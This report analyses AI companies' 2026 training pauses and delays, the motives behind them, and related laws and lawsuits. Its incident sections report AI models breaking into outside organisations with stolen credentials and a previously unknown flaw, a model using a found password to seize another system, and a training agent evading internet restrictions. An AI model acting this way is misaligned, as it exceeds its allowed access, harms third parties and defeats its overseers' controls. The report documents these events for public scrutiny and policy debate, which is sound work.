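Anthropic's longest delay was in releasing Claude Mythos, a model it had already built. When it announced Mythos in April 2026, it judged the model too risky for public release, the first time it had said that of any model, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI had done something similar in 2019 with GPT-2, which it feared people would use to write convincing fake text. According to the blog Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably lost much of a lead of several months.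 Anthropic let selected organisations use Mythos, and Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* describes how an unauthorised group also got in on the day of the announcement through a contractor's access.

On 4 June Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, in which it offered to pause if its competitors at the frontier verifiably did the same. The offer is very close to what Stop the AI Race asks of the heads of AI companies, and of everything in the table it comes closest to granting a protest group's demand. Anthropic would give up nothing unless its rivals accepted. The company had also filed confidential papers for its share sale three days before publication, and Fortune (2026) reported that some observers suspected it of stirring up hype.

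It is unclear whether the offer still stands, because Amodei wrote in a November essay that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". Mowshowitz, in his review of the essay, takes this to mean a pause without China, and wants Amodei to say whether he would favour one that included everybody.

### The break-ins

OpenAI announced on 21 July that its AI had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The AI had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown security flaw, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. On 18 August OpenAI said it had put a two-week pause on some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for success. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August.

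Altman told the journalist Alex Heath that OpenAI was studying "various degrees of misalignment", meaning behaviour its developers had not intended. Heath (2026) adds in *Will Anthropic slow down?* that OpenAI's expanded monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing used by the work it monitors. Unlike the pause, this extra computing continues for as long as the monitoring does.

Anthropic then reviewed 141,000 of its own test runs and said on 30 July that Claude had broken into three organisations. It stopped outside security tests of unreleased models and briefly stopped its own, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). It also paused some of its riskier reinforcement learning. The prospectus later described test failures in which four models had reached real computer systems, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. NDTV reports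 that in one of them, an early version of a model found a stored password while pursuing an impossible task and used it to take control of another organisation's system.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards nonprofit, welcomed the pauses as a first step. But he told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

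OpenAI soon had to make another such decision. On 20 September an agent in a training run got around the company's internet restrictions and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and said it would pause other training, testing and use of its most capable models when they operate software tools. A week later, after its researchers raised safety concerns, it shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The product was close to sale, and customers could see that it had not arrived.

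Meta said in August that its Muse AI had also hacked another company during a test. Google disclosed in September, only after the Wall Street Journal asked, that Gemini had hacked three companies in May. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in September that his company had delayed Muse over safety and security, though he implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down. Google announced no comparable delay.

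### Nine hours in September

Many people inside the companies also wanted a slower pace. Fortune quotes Anthropic as saying that some of its senior leaders and many employees had signed a July letter on the subject. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in early September and warned that AI could kill everyone. According to The State of AI, he had joined the company earlier in the year because of its reputation for safety. He thought its safety work was sincere but hard to protect while competitors kept advancing.

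On Saturday 12 September, at 10 a.m. in New York, Amodei published an essay arguing that developers must slow down enough for safety work to keep up. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour later, Altman agreed at 12.30, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the essay's direction at 7 p.m. Altman also said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do.

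A company could take only one of Amodei's three steps alone, which was to give outside evaluators access like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this and OpenAI promised to match it. The evaluators have started work, but Mowshowitz says neither company gives them the full access it promised, partly to protect trade secrets. The other two steps were cooperation among democratic governments and companies to set the pace, and coordination with China. David Sacks, a former Trump adviser who opposes a slowdown, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, people would know they wanted only to capture their regulators or influence an election.

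On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The firms agreed to internal safety controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Nobody can enforce the accord in court, and Trump called it "morally binding". It covers conduct, and a firm could comply fully while training as many models as before.

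### The November delay

Eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, Amodei (2026) proposed five principles for a federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and listed what his company had already done. Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to better protect its weights and improve the model's alignment, meaning how closely its behaviour matches what its developers intend. It would wait longer if the work was not ready by then. In the passage that StanislavKrym (2026) reproduces in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei says that no incident caused the delay. He calls six weeks "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

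Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff from model development to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). It now trains its most sensitive models only on computing clusters with tight access limits. Smaller research projects continued, and UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Amodei expects them to make up for some of the lost time, but by no means all.

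Anthropic will wait 14 days before using any new model that advances the frontier for research meant to make later models more capable, though safety and security researchers may use the model during that time. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the wait a small first step towards limiting recursive self-improvement. He wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

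On the same day, OpenAI published a statement in which Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it. They asked other developers to promise the same. The statement contains no threshold, date or enforcement body, as Tech Trenches points out, so no outsider could tell whether OpenAI was keeping its promise.

### Can anyone tell that the delay happened?

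Tech Trenches makes the fullest case against Anthropic. Nobody outside the company saw the original date in November or will see training begin in January. The company had also mentioned the delay a month earlier, as a risk to investors in the prospectus it filed on 26 October. After the listing, Amodei presented it as an example to the industry. Meanwhile, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and two more models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November.

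Anthropic had already disclosed the delay in its prospectus, which makes Amodei's essay less newsworthy but the delay more credible. A company that invents a fact in a prospectus risks lawsuits from its shareholders, and Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic did move something. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) gives only one reason from the prospectus, protecting the weights from theft, while Amodei's essay adds alignment. A thief who copied the weights would have Anthropic's main product, so any company with a secret to protect might have accepted the delay to prevent theft alone.

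The releases in September and November are weak evidence against the delay. Anthropic had pretrained those models long before, and a run that starts in January, six weeks late, would affect products later in 2027. A commenter called Archimedes on StanislavKrym's post raises a more serious doubt. Anthropic may have just finished pretraining one set of models and moved on to later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. If so, the company would have kept its usual schedule and described part of it as a delay. Anthropic was also short of computing power in the third quarter, so a later start would have freed chips it needed.

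Another commenter, Jacob Young, replied that an employee would probably expose such a public false claim. Anthropic could settle the matter more directly, because evaluators it has already let in could confirm when the company planned to start and when it did. Researchers from METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff between August and October. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, but a date would reveal very little to a competitor.

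Other critics accept that the delay happened but think it is too short. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, had compared the industry to a car driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour, and had taken Amodei's first essay as an offer to slow to 50. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) now says the offer amounts to slowing to 85. He imagines that six more generations of Claude follow once self-improvement takes off. Waiting 14 days after each would add 12 weeks in all, while waiting the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants from Congress for each would add 12 to 18 months.

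METR's findings suggest that a company can delay a model by six weeks and still be speeding up. METR estimated that Anthropic is improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Even if all progress stopped for six weeks, the other 46 weeks of the year at double speed would bring as much progress as 92 weeks at the earlier pace.

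In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) calls Dario's essay a step in the right direction. His group, the AI Futures Project, thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown. The United States is nowhere near that far ahead of China, so a slowdown that long would need an international agreement.

Roger Dearnaley, another commenter, defends Anthropic's refusal to stop alone. In his example, the development of very powerful AI has an 80 per cent chance of going well if Anthropic gets there first and 60 per cent if anyone else does. A company that believed this would expect leaving the race to make disaster more likely. His figures are only illustrations, though, and every developer tends to think it is the careful one. The reasoning also leaves out the chance that rivals would slow down if the leader did.

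### Why a 16 per cent rise says little

Anthropic's shares rose by $14.57, or 15.9 per cent, on the day of the essay and closed at $106.45, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Investors had known about the delay for five weeks, and several other things pushed the price up, so the rise does not show that they like a company that slows down.

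MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global stock indexes at the close of trading that day, so funds that track those indexes had to buy the shares. EconoTimes' *ANT Climbs as MSCI’s Dec. 1 Anthropic Addition Approaches* (2026) reports that the shares had risen about 11 per cent the previous trading day. CFi.CN's *AI安全框架与MSCI纳入提振Anthropic股价* (2026) adds that several Wall Street firms had just begun recommending the stock, with price targets of up to $135, and that the fall below the offer price had attracted bargain hunters. It also suggests that the essay reassured some investors.

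Anthropic's shares had been volatile since they listed. They opened at $111.50 and fell as low as $73.85 six days later, according to *Anthropic-Aktie vor dem Sprung in den NASDAQ 100* (2026). On 3 December, after Nasdaq said it would add the company to its index of 100 large firms, they rose another 8.3 per cent. Anthropic had sold only a small part of the company to the public, so purchases by index funds could move the price a lot.

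The essay also gave shareholders good news. Amodei wrote that Anthropic was replacing outside software with its own, and that Claude had sped up the work. Mynavi News reports that shares in the software companies Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell that day as a result. Although the essay was about slowing down, some investors evidently took it as a sign of how much Claude can do.

Even without these complications, the share price could hardly have shown what the delay cost. By the earlier estimate, a six-week delay would reduce the company's value by about $12 billion, or roughly 90 cents a share, but that value rose by about $190 billion that day. Becht and colleagues could look for a 1 per cent effect in oil shares because they had 25 separate dates and years of prices to compare against, whereas Anthropic's shares had been trading for seven days.

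### Google's releases

Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Google says the last of them ranks first on an index of coding agents. In September, Logan Kilpatrick, who works on Google's AI products, said the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement. Also in September, Hassabis endorsed Amodei's call to slow down.

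Google may have finished training these models before September, so their release doesn't prove that it ignored the call. But Google never said it had slowed anything. Its releases also limit what Anthropic's delay could achieve. If Google is level with Anthropic, customers and rival researchers still get a better model as soon as Google finishes one, so the most advanced AI improves almost as fast as before. Altria faced the same problem with cigarettes, since its rivals would have supplied most of the smokers it turned away.

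### What caused the delays

Incidents best explain OpenAI's pauses in August and September and Anthropic's in the summer. Each pause came within weeks of a break-in or escape and covered the kind of work that had gone wrong, and the company named the incident as its reason. But incidents did not always lead to a pause, since Google reported three break-ins and no pause. Incidents also cannot explain why Anthropic withheld Mythos for four months. Amodei says no incident was behind the November delay, although the summer's break-ins must have shown Anthropic how weak some of its controls were.

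The best evidence that staff pressure led developers to hold back is the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, because OpenAI's own researchers raised the concerns. The letter and Coxon's resignation also suggest that staff pressure played a part, and Amodei's essay came only a few days after the resignation. However, some of Anthropic's senior leaders also signed the letter, so it was not simply a demand from employees to their bosses.

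Amodei also describes a slower kind of pressure that works through hiring. He asks candidates who join Anthropic because of a safety practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes the idea but warns that candidates may name a safety practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. If Amodei is right, AI developers have a reason to make concessions because they compete for a small number of researchers who care about safety, a reason cigarette makers mostly lacked.

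Fear of regulation is the motive that best fits the September calls. Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a bill to ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development, elections were 51 days away, and legislators were pressing the House Speaker to act. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown with terms set by others. Cigarette makers offered to give up television advertising in similar circumstances. But Trump opposed a slowdown, and the companies had paused some training before the Sanders bill appeared.

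One commenter noticed that Anthropic's delay would end at about the time the new Congress met. But Anthropic had decided on the delay by 26 October, more than a week before the elections, so the results did not influence the decision, though fear of a future law may have.

Commercial motives are hard to separate from the others. Tech Trenches lists Anthropic's warnings beside its product launches and financing, but admits that it cannot prove anyone timed them. Anthropic was preparing its share sale from June to November and released a new model every few weeks, so almost any warning it published then would have come close to a release or the share sale. EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026), an article from The Conversation, suggests that a slowdown could also shut out smaller competitors, give the companies time to recover their costs, and give them an excuse if progress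 stalls. METR's results are evidence against the last of these motives, at least at Anthropic.

A company that wanted to shut out competitors would ask for a law. It would gain nothing by holding back its own model while they kept going, though it might do so to make its request seem sincere. The stronger commercial explanations are simpler: securing its weights protects Anthropic's product, and looking careful attracts staff and customers. Its valuation rose from about $380 billion in April to $965 billion by June, while the public still could not use Mythos. The restriction evidently did the company no serious harm, though the rise does not show that it helped.

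No public evidence connects any of the delays to outside protest. Anthropic and OpenAI have not credited protesters, and the delays they announced fell far short of the halt that PauseAI and Trazzi's group want. The November protests were also small. Tech Trenches mentions more than a hundred people outside Anthropic's offices and a coalition, organised by the Center for AI Safety, that declared Anthropic was not a safe laboratory. Companies might still have responded to protest without saying so. Historians learned what Philip Morris thought of INFACT's boycott only from papers released through lawsuits, and no comparable papers from an AI developer have become public.

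The movement may have had more influence through the companies' own staff. Weber and colleagues found that German activists affected drug companies mainly by dividing their managers, and the July letter asked for a milder version of what outsiders had been demanding since 2023. But the industry also influenced the movement. Trazzi worked in AI before he organised marches, and Amodei was writing about the dangers of AI in 2016, seven years before PauseAI existed. Anthropic's founders agreed with part of the protesters' case from the start, so the company might have made much the same decisions without the movement.

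### How lasting the concessions are

The table below rates the AI companies' promises on the same four tests used to sort the cigarette and oil companies' offers. In the third column, a delay to training counts as a loss of future sales.

| Step | Binding | Outsiders could check it | Cost sales | Kept when dropping it would have paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic's pledge to stop, 2023** | No | Partly | Anthropic never paused under it | No |
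| **Withholding Mythos** | No | Yes | Yes | For four months |
| **Anthropic's offer to pause with rivals** | No | Nothing to check yet | No | Untested |
| **Anthropic's summer pauses** | No | No | Little | For some weeks |
| **OpenAI's August pauses** | No | No | A little | For some weeks |
| **OpenAI's September pause** | No | No | Probably | Too early to tell |
| **Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra** | No | Yes | Yes | So far |
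| **Access for evaluators** | No | Partly | No | Only in part |
| **White House accord** | No | Through auditors | No | Too early to tell |
| **Six-week pretraining delay** | No | Not the dates | Probably | Until January at least |
| **14-day wait** | No | No | Slightly | Too early to tell |

None of these steps was binding, so each company, unlike DuPont with CFCs, could end its pause when it chose. The accord might have helped because six firms signed it together, but it has no legal force and does not limit training.

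The record contradicts the strictest form of the hypothesis. Cigarette and oil companies almost never gave up sales unless they expected a law, a lawsuit or a better product, yet AI developers stopped some training and withheld finished models before any law required it. Anthropic's restraint with Mythos is the strongest example. It lasted four months, outsiders could see it, and the company lost part of its lead as a result. It also began before Anthropic had discovered its models' break-ins and before the Sanders bill. OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is the second strongest, though by then the company had both incidents and legislation to worry about.

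However, neither decision was a concession to a movement, because no movement had asked for it. The hypothesis concerns demands, and campaigners demanded that companies stop training more capable models. The companies refused, apart from an offer that depended on all their rivals joining. They also kept the delays short. Even on the pessimistic estimate, a six-week delay would cause Anthropic a one-time loss of about 12 per cent of a year's sales, and OpenAI resumed its paused August training within weeks.

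Luders's grid predicted that developers would resist such a weak movement, and in a sense they did. Fear of their own models gave them another reason to hold back, but that motive weakens when a rival is catching up, as it did when Anthropic removed its pledge in February. A harder test comes in January, when Anthropic must decide whether its security and alignment work is good enough to begin pretraining. If it waits longer while Google keeps releasing models, it will give up much more than it did in the first six weeks.

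## Laws and lawsuits that bear on AI training

Anthropic will not need anyone's permission to begin pretraining its next model in January. American and European laws require the largest developers to describe their risks, test their models and report accidents, but as of the end of 2026 none of these laws stops a company from training a more capable model.

### What developers must already do

Legislators usually identify the most powerful models by the number of calculations used to train them. American laws mostly set the threshold at 10^26 operations. A chip that completes 400 trillion useful operations a second would take almost 8,000 years to do that many, and 30,000 such chips would take about three months.

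The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at a tenth of that amount. Developers of models above the threshold must test them for serious risks, reduce those risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents. They must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a training run will cross the threshold. Since August 2026 the Commission has had the power to demand documents, evaluate models, impose fines and order a company to take a model off the European market. It therefore learns about a large training run before it ends but can act only on the finished product. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of the previous year's worldwide sales. For Anthropic in 2026, that was about $138 million, less than the company's current daily revenue.

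California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, issue a report with each new model, report serious incidents to the state within 15 days and protect employees who raise concerns. The maximum penalty for a violation is $1 million, about what Anthropic earns in eight minutes. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with California's law and keeps its own separate policy, so a company can satisfy a disclosure law without disclosing how it really makes decisions.

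### The bill that reached training

California nearly enacted a much stronger law in 2024. Under SB 1047, before training a model at a cost of more than $100 million, a developer would have had to secure the weights, write a safety plan and make sure it could shut the model down. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for changes, got some of them, and then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, arguing that a rule based on size would miss smaller models that could be just as dangerous.

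SB 53, which replaced SB 1047 a year later, dropped the duties that applied before training, and Anthropic endorsed the new bill. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that companies like his had promoted transparency laws because nothing stronger seemed possible, and that such laws are not enough.

Developers have also disagreed about liability. OpenAI supported a 2026 Illinois bill that would shield a developer from liability for a disaster that killed 100 or more people, as long as the developer had published safety reports and had not caused the disaster deliberately or recklessly. Anthropic opposed it. The shield resembles the limits on smokers' lawsuits that cigarette makers sought from Congress in 1997.

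### Who gets to write the rules

The AI industry has put more effort into influencing which government may regulate it than into fighting any particular limit on training. Leading the Future, a political fund that started in 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments, wants one national standard in place of separate state laws. Its first backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It campaigned against Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, when he ran for Congress. Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group, Public First Action, which supports candidates who want AI safeguards.

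The companies argue for a national standard on the grounds that fifty sets of rules would be expensive to follow. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that pre-emption would save the federal government $600 billion by 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue the group expects from faster AI adoption, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the group's own forecast.

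Congress has so far refused to ban state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban from a budget bill. President Trump then tried to weaken the laws without Congress, through a December 2025 executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge them in court and also cut some broadband funding to states with "onerous" ones (Broadband Breakfast, *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026). Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one in May 2026, before any court had ruled on challenges from xAI and the Justice Department. In Utah, a Republican's bill requiring safety plans passed a House committee unanimously but failed in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable".

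In June 2026 two members of the House, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, circulated a draft that would have frozen state AI laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. More than 200 state legislators objected. In July Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would bar new state requirements on developers only in risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. In November Trahan proposed letting stricter state laws stand in those three areas too. Lawyers call this floor pre-emption, because the federal rule sets a minimum.

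In 1965, Congress favoured cigarette makers by requiring only a mild warning label and barring states from requiring a stronger one. AI companies face a more hostile Congress. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), more than half of voters in an exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice, and Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats from January. Those majorities are still short of the 290 House votes and 67 Senate votes needed to override a presidential veto.

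### What Amodei and Altman proposed

Amodei's essay of 30 November outlined a federal law for the largest developers only. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* sets out its five principles:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using it internally, as well as before release.
- Government agencies or licensed testers would test models, and regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use.
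- Outside evaluators would work inside every frontier company, much as bank supervisors do in banks.
- A much more capable model could not help to build its successors for 60 to 90 days, except in safety work, and a qualified agency could extend the wait.
- Regulators would block models that passed certain capability thresholds unless safety had improved to match.

The waiting period would slow self-improvement less than its length suggests, because developers could go on using older models. Suppose that a company's present model takes 120 days to build a successor, and that each new model does research twice as fast as the one before. These are invented figures, but they show how the rule works:

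| Days needed to build | No wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First successor** | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| **Second successor** | 60 | 90 | 105 |
| **Third successor** | 30 | 60 | 60 |
| **Fourth successor** | 15 | 30 | 45 |
| **Total** | 225 | 300 | 330 |

With a 60-day wait, the old model does half the work on the second successor in the first 60 days, and the first successor does the other half in the next 30. Development still speeds up, but the company takes a third longer to reach the fourth successor than it would without a wait, and nearly 50% longer if the wait is 90 days. The company could weaken the rule by releasing many small improvements, none of them "much more capable" than the last.

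The fifth principle would limit scaling more directly. Amodei prefers capability thresholds to a cap on computing power, but he does not say where to set them and would leave that to an agency.

OpenAI's statement of the same day has two principles, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). One would limit how far AI may surpass people, though the limit could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. The other would require proof that safeguards work before AI passes each capability threshold. The first threshold would depend mainly on whether people can still monitor what a model is doing.

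OpenAI wants to set the thresholds partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the correct next word a probability *p* each time, then over *N* words

*perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)*

A model that gave four correct words probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 would have a perplexity of about 2.8, meaning it was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.8 equally likely words. A better model has a lower perplexity. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, according to UA.News. Perplexity also tracks progress in pretraining more closely than in the later stages, when a model can become much better at using software tools or breaking into computers without predicting ordinary text any better. OpenAI would therefore use it alongside other tests.

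| Rule or proposal | Status in December 2026 | Could it stop a training run? |
|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act** | In force | No, only the sale of a finished model |
| **California's SB 53** | In force | No |
| **New York's RAISE Act** | In force from January 2027 | No |
| **FRONTIER Act** | House bill | No provision known |
| **Amodei's five principles** | Outline for a law | Yes |
| **OpenAI's limits** | Statement, with no enforcer | Only if companies obeyed |
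| **Casar and Sanders's ban** | Bill in Congress | Yes, for superintelligence |

Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to outlaw superintelligence permanently. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Casar's reply to Amodei's essay: "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better."

### Would the rules protect the leaders?

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, thinks Amodei's law would let established companies write the rules and then keep others out. According to Freedom Bunker, he also objects that Amodei says a great deal about controlling AI but nothing about controlling the officials who could switch it off.

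Amodei's outline exempts smaller companies, which weakens the first charge. A start-up making videos would have no new duties. A company about to reach the frontier would need auditors, evaluators and perhaps a regulator's approval, but anyone who can pay for a training run of 10^26 operations can probably afford these too. The wait would also hold back the leaders first and let others close the gap. Allyn (2026), in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, reports critics who instead expect a slowdown to consolidate the leaders' power. They would be right if the thresholds were set just above the leaders' current models and only companies with large safety teams could get past them.

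The tobacco industry's record suggests a better test: whether a company also seeks protection from lawsuits or from stricter state rules. Amodei asks for neither. He wants states to remain free to set stricter rules, and says complying with a federal law should not excuse a company from paying for harm it causes. However, UA.News reports that someone leaked a bill Anthropic had been promoting in October, and that one of its lobbyists then promised to revise it, including the part on whether federal rules would override state ones. Embarrassment over the leak may have influenced Amodei's position on the states.

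The companies reply that only law can bind their rivals. OpenAI says its September pause had a "real competitive cost" and that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether others follow comparable standards. Mint's *People must remain in control of future* quotes OpenAI's argument that shared standards would stop cautious companies from falling behind. Google's run of releases this autumn shows that this risk is real. But OpenAI's statement doesn't specify who would enforce the standards, and the company's president helped pay for the campaign against state laws. The charge of self-interest therefore fits OpenAI better than Anthropic, though Anthropic would also gain if its rivals had to match the safety spending it has already chosen.

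An American law would not bind Chinese developers. Amodei wants to pair it with tighter controls on chip exports and on Chinese companies' remote use of data centres. Those controls would benefit Anthropic with or without the safety rules.

### Suits over what chatbots told people

OpenAI faces dozens of private lawsuits from people who blame ChatGPT for suicides, mental breakdowns or violence. The plaintiffs include survivors of a 2025 shooting at Florida State University and relatives of its victims. *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026) reports OpenAI's defence that a chatbot maker isn't liable when a criminal uses factual information, and that ChatGPT is not a product, which would put it outside the law on defective products. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida decided that a chatbot app could count as a product and let a mother sue Character.AI over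 her son's death. Character.AI settled in January 2026, so no appeal court reviewed that reasoning.

In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, and eight more followed on 14 October. Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) notes that seven of the eight have Republican attorneys general. The eight states accuse the company of deceiving users about ChatGPT's safety and of creating a public nuisance. They also cite the break-ins, and Idaho warns of "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse", according to Associated Press' *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026).

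Most of the states' requests concern conduct and design, such as better protection for teenagers. But they also ask the courts to bar OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models are aligned with human values. No developer can prove that today, so a judge who granted the request as written would stop much of OpenAI's research.

Florida has gone furthest, asking in September for a temporary order barring OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. According to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*, the judge had not ruled by mid-November. OpenAI responded that it had already paused training its most capable models and that governments should set rules for the whole industry. A voluntary pause is also useful in court, because a judge has less reason to order a company to do what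 it says it is already doing. Cigarette makers similarly used voluntary advertising codes to argue against new laws.

### A suit to freeze the frontier

On 12 November four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs want a judge to bar the companies from developing or deploying anything more capable than their best current models. This is a pure volume demand, almost word for word the one made by PauseAI and Trazzi's marchers.

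The nonprofits rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a court stop a business practice that breaks another law. They say the companies are creating a public nuisance, accessing computers without authorisation and violating the state's policy on safe AI development. California also bars developers from arguing in their defence that the AI acted on its own.

Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) consists largely of the defendants' own words. It quotes Altman's 2015 remark that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world", Amodei's estimate of a 25 per cent chance that things go very badly, and Anthropic's warning to investors that insurers might be unable to cover a catastrophe.

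The case still faces serious obstacles. Private plaintiffs under this law can win court orders and refunds but not damages, and they must have lost money or property themselves. California's highest court has accepted that an organisation can meet that condition by spending staff time to counter a harmful practice, so the nonprofits may meet it. A judge would decide the case without a jury, as in Mississippi's tobacco suit. But the judge would have to halt work at five of the world's most valuable companies because of a disaster that has not happened, when the legislature knew of the danger and chose to require disclosure instead. The Dutch appeal court declined to set a percentage for Shell's emissions cuts even after finding that the company had a duty to make them.

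### Documents, damages and the decision to train

In late September an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. The FTC can demand internal documents without suing, but it normally keeps them confidential, so they would help other plaintiffs only if the agency went to court. In July the FTC sought comments on a policy statement that would treat some state AI laws as pre-empted, so the states cannot be sure of its support.

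Lawsuits have already made some of the industry's internal documents public. In Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI, the court released private notes in which Brockman weighed turning the nonprofit into a profit-making company. Documents showing what a company knew about a particular model before it trained or released it would matter more for training: which tests the model failed, who objected, and how long managers waited to report a break-in. Florida and the eight states have the best chance of getting these, because their claims cover both safety testing and runaway agents. Congress could get them sooner. After Democrats won both chambers, Senator Edward Markey wrote that they would need "to plant new forests" for all their subpoenas.

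Damages for past harm would probably not slow training, just as they would not make Exxon pump less oil. The largest payment so far from training itself is the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The settlement changed how the company could get books but did not lead it to train less.

The states could win more than that. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay $18 billion, about 9 per cent of its 2025 revenue, and to change Facebook and Instagram to settle child-safety claims by nearly every state. State consumer laws allow a penalty for each violation, up to $10,000 in Arizona if the violation is wilful. If a judge there counted one violation for each of 200,000 teenage users, the maximum penalty would be $2 billion, although judges seldom award the maximum. A payment like Meta's would be twice the high estimate of the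 cost of Anthropic's six-week delay, but it would mainly give OpenAI a reason to make ChatGPT safer for teenagers.

Liability for future harm is different, because a company can reduce it by waiting. A delay is worthwhile for shareholders if

*fall in the chance of disaster × what the disaster would cost the company > cost of the delay*

If a disaster would wipe out all of Anthropic's value, $1.1 trillion at the offer price, a six-week delay costing $0.8 billion would pay for itself by lowering the chance of that disaster by 0.07 percentage points. If the delay cost $8.3 billion, it would have to lower the chance by 0.75 points. But a company cannot lose more than it is worth, so it will still take too little care to prevent a disaster that would cost the public far more. The Illinois bill would weaken even this incentive. Keeping ordinary liability, as Amodei wants, would preserve it.

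### How the tobacco cases compare

| | Cigarette makers | AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| **Identifiable victims** | Smokers, whose illness took decades | Users and families now, nobody yet for the largest risks |
| **Public body with a countable loss** | States that paid Medicaid bills | States that rely mostly on penalties |
| **Evidence of knowledge** | Hidden until leaks and lawsuits | Warnings public, test results mostly private |
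| **First private suits to first state suit** | 40 years | Less than a year for OpenAI |
| **First state suit to national settlement** | Four and a half years | None yet |

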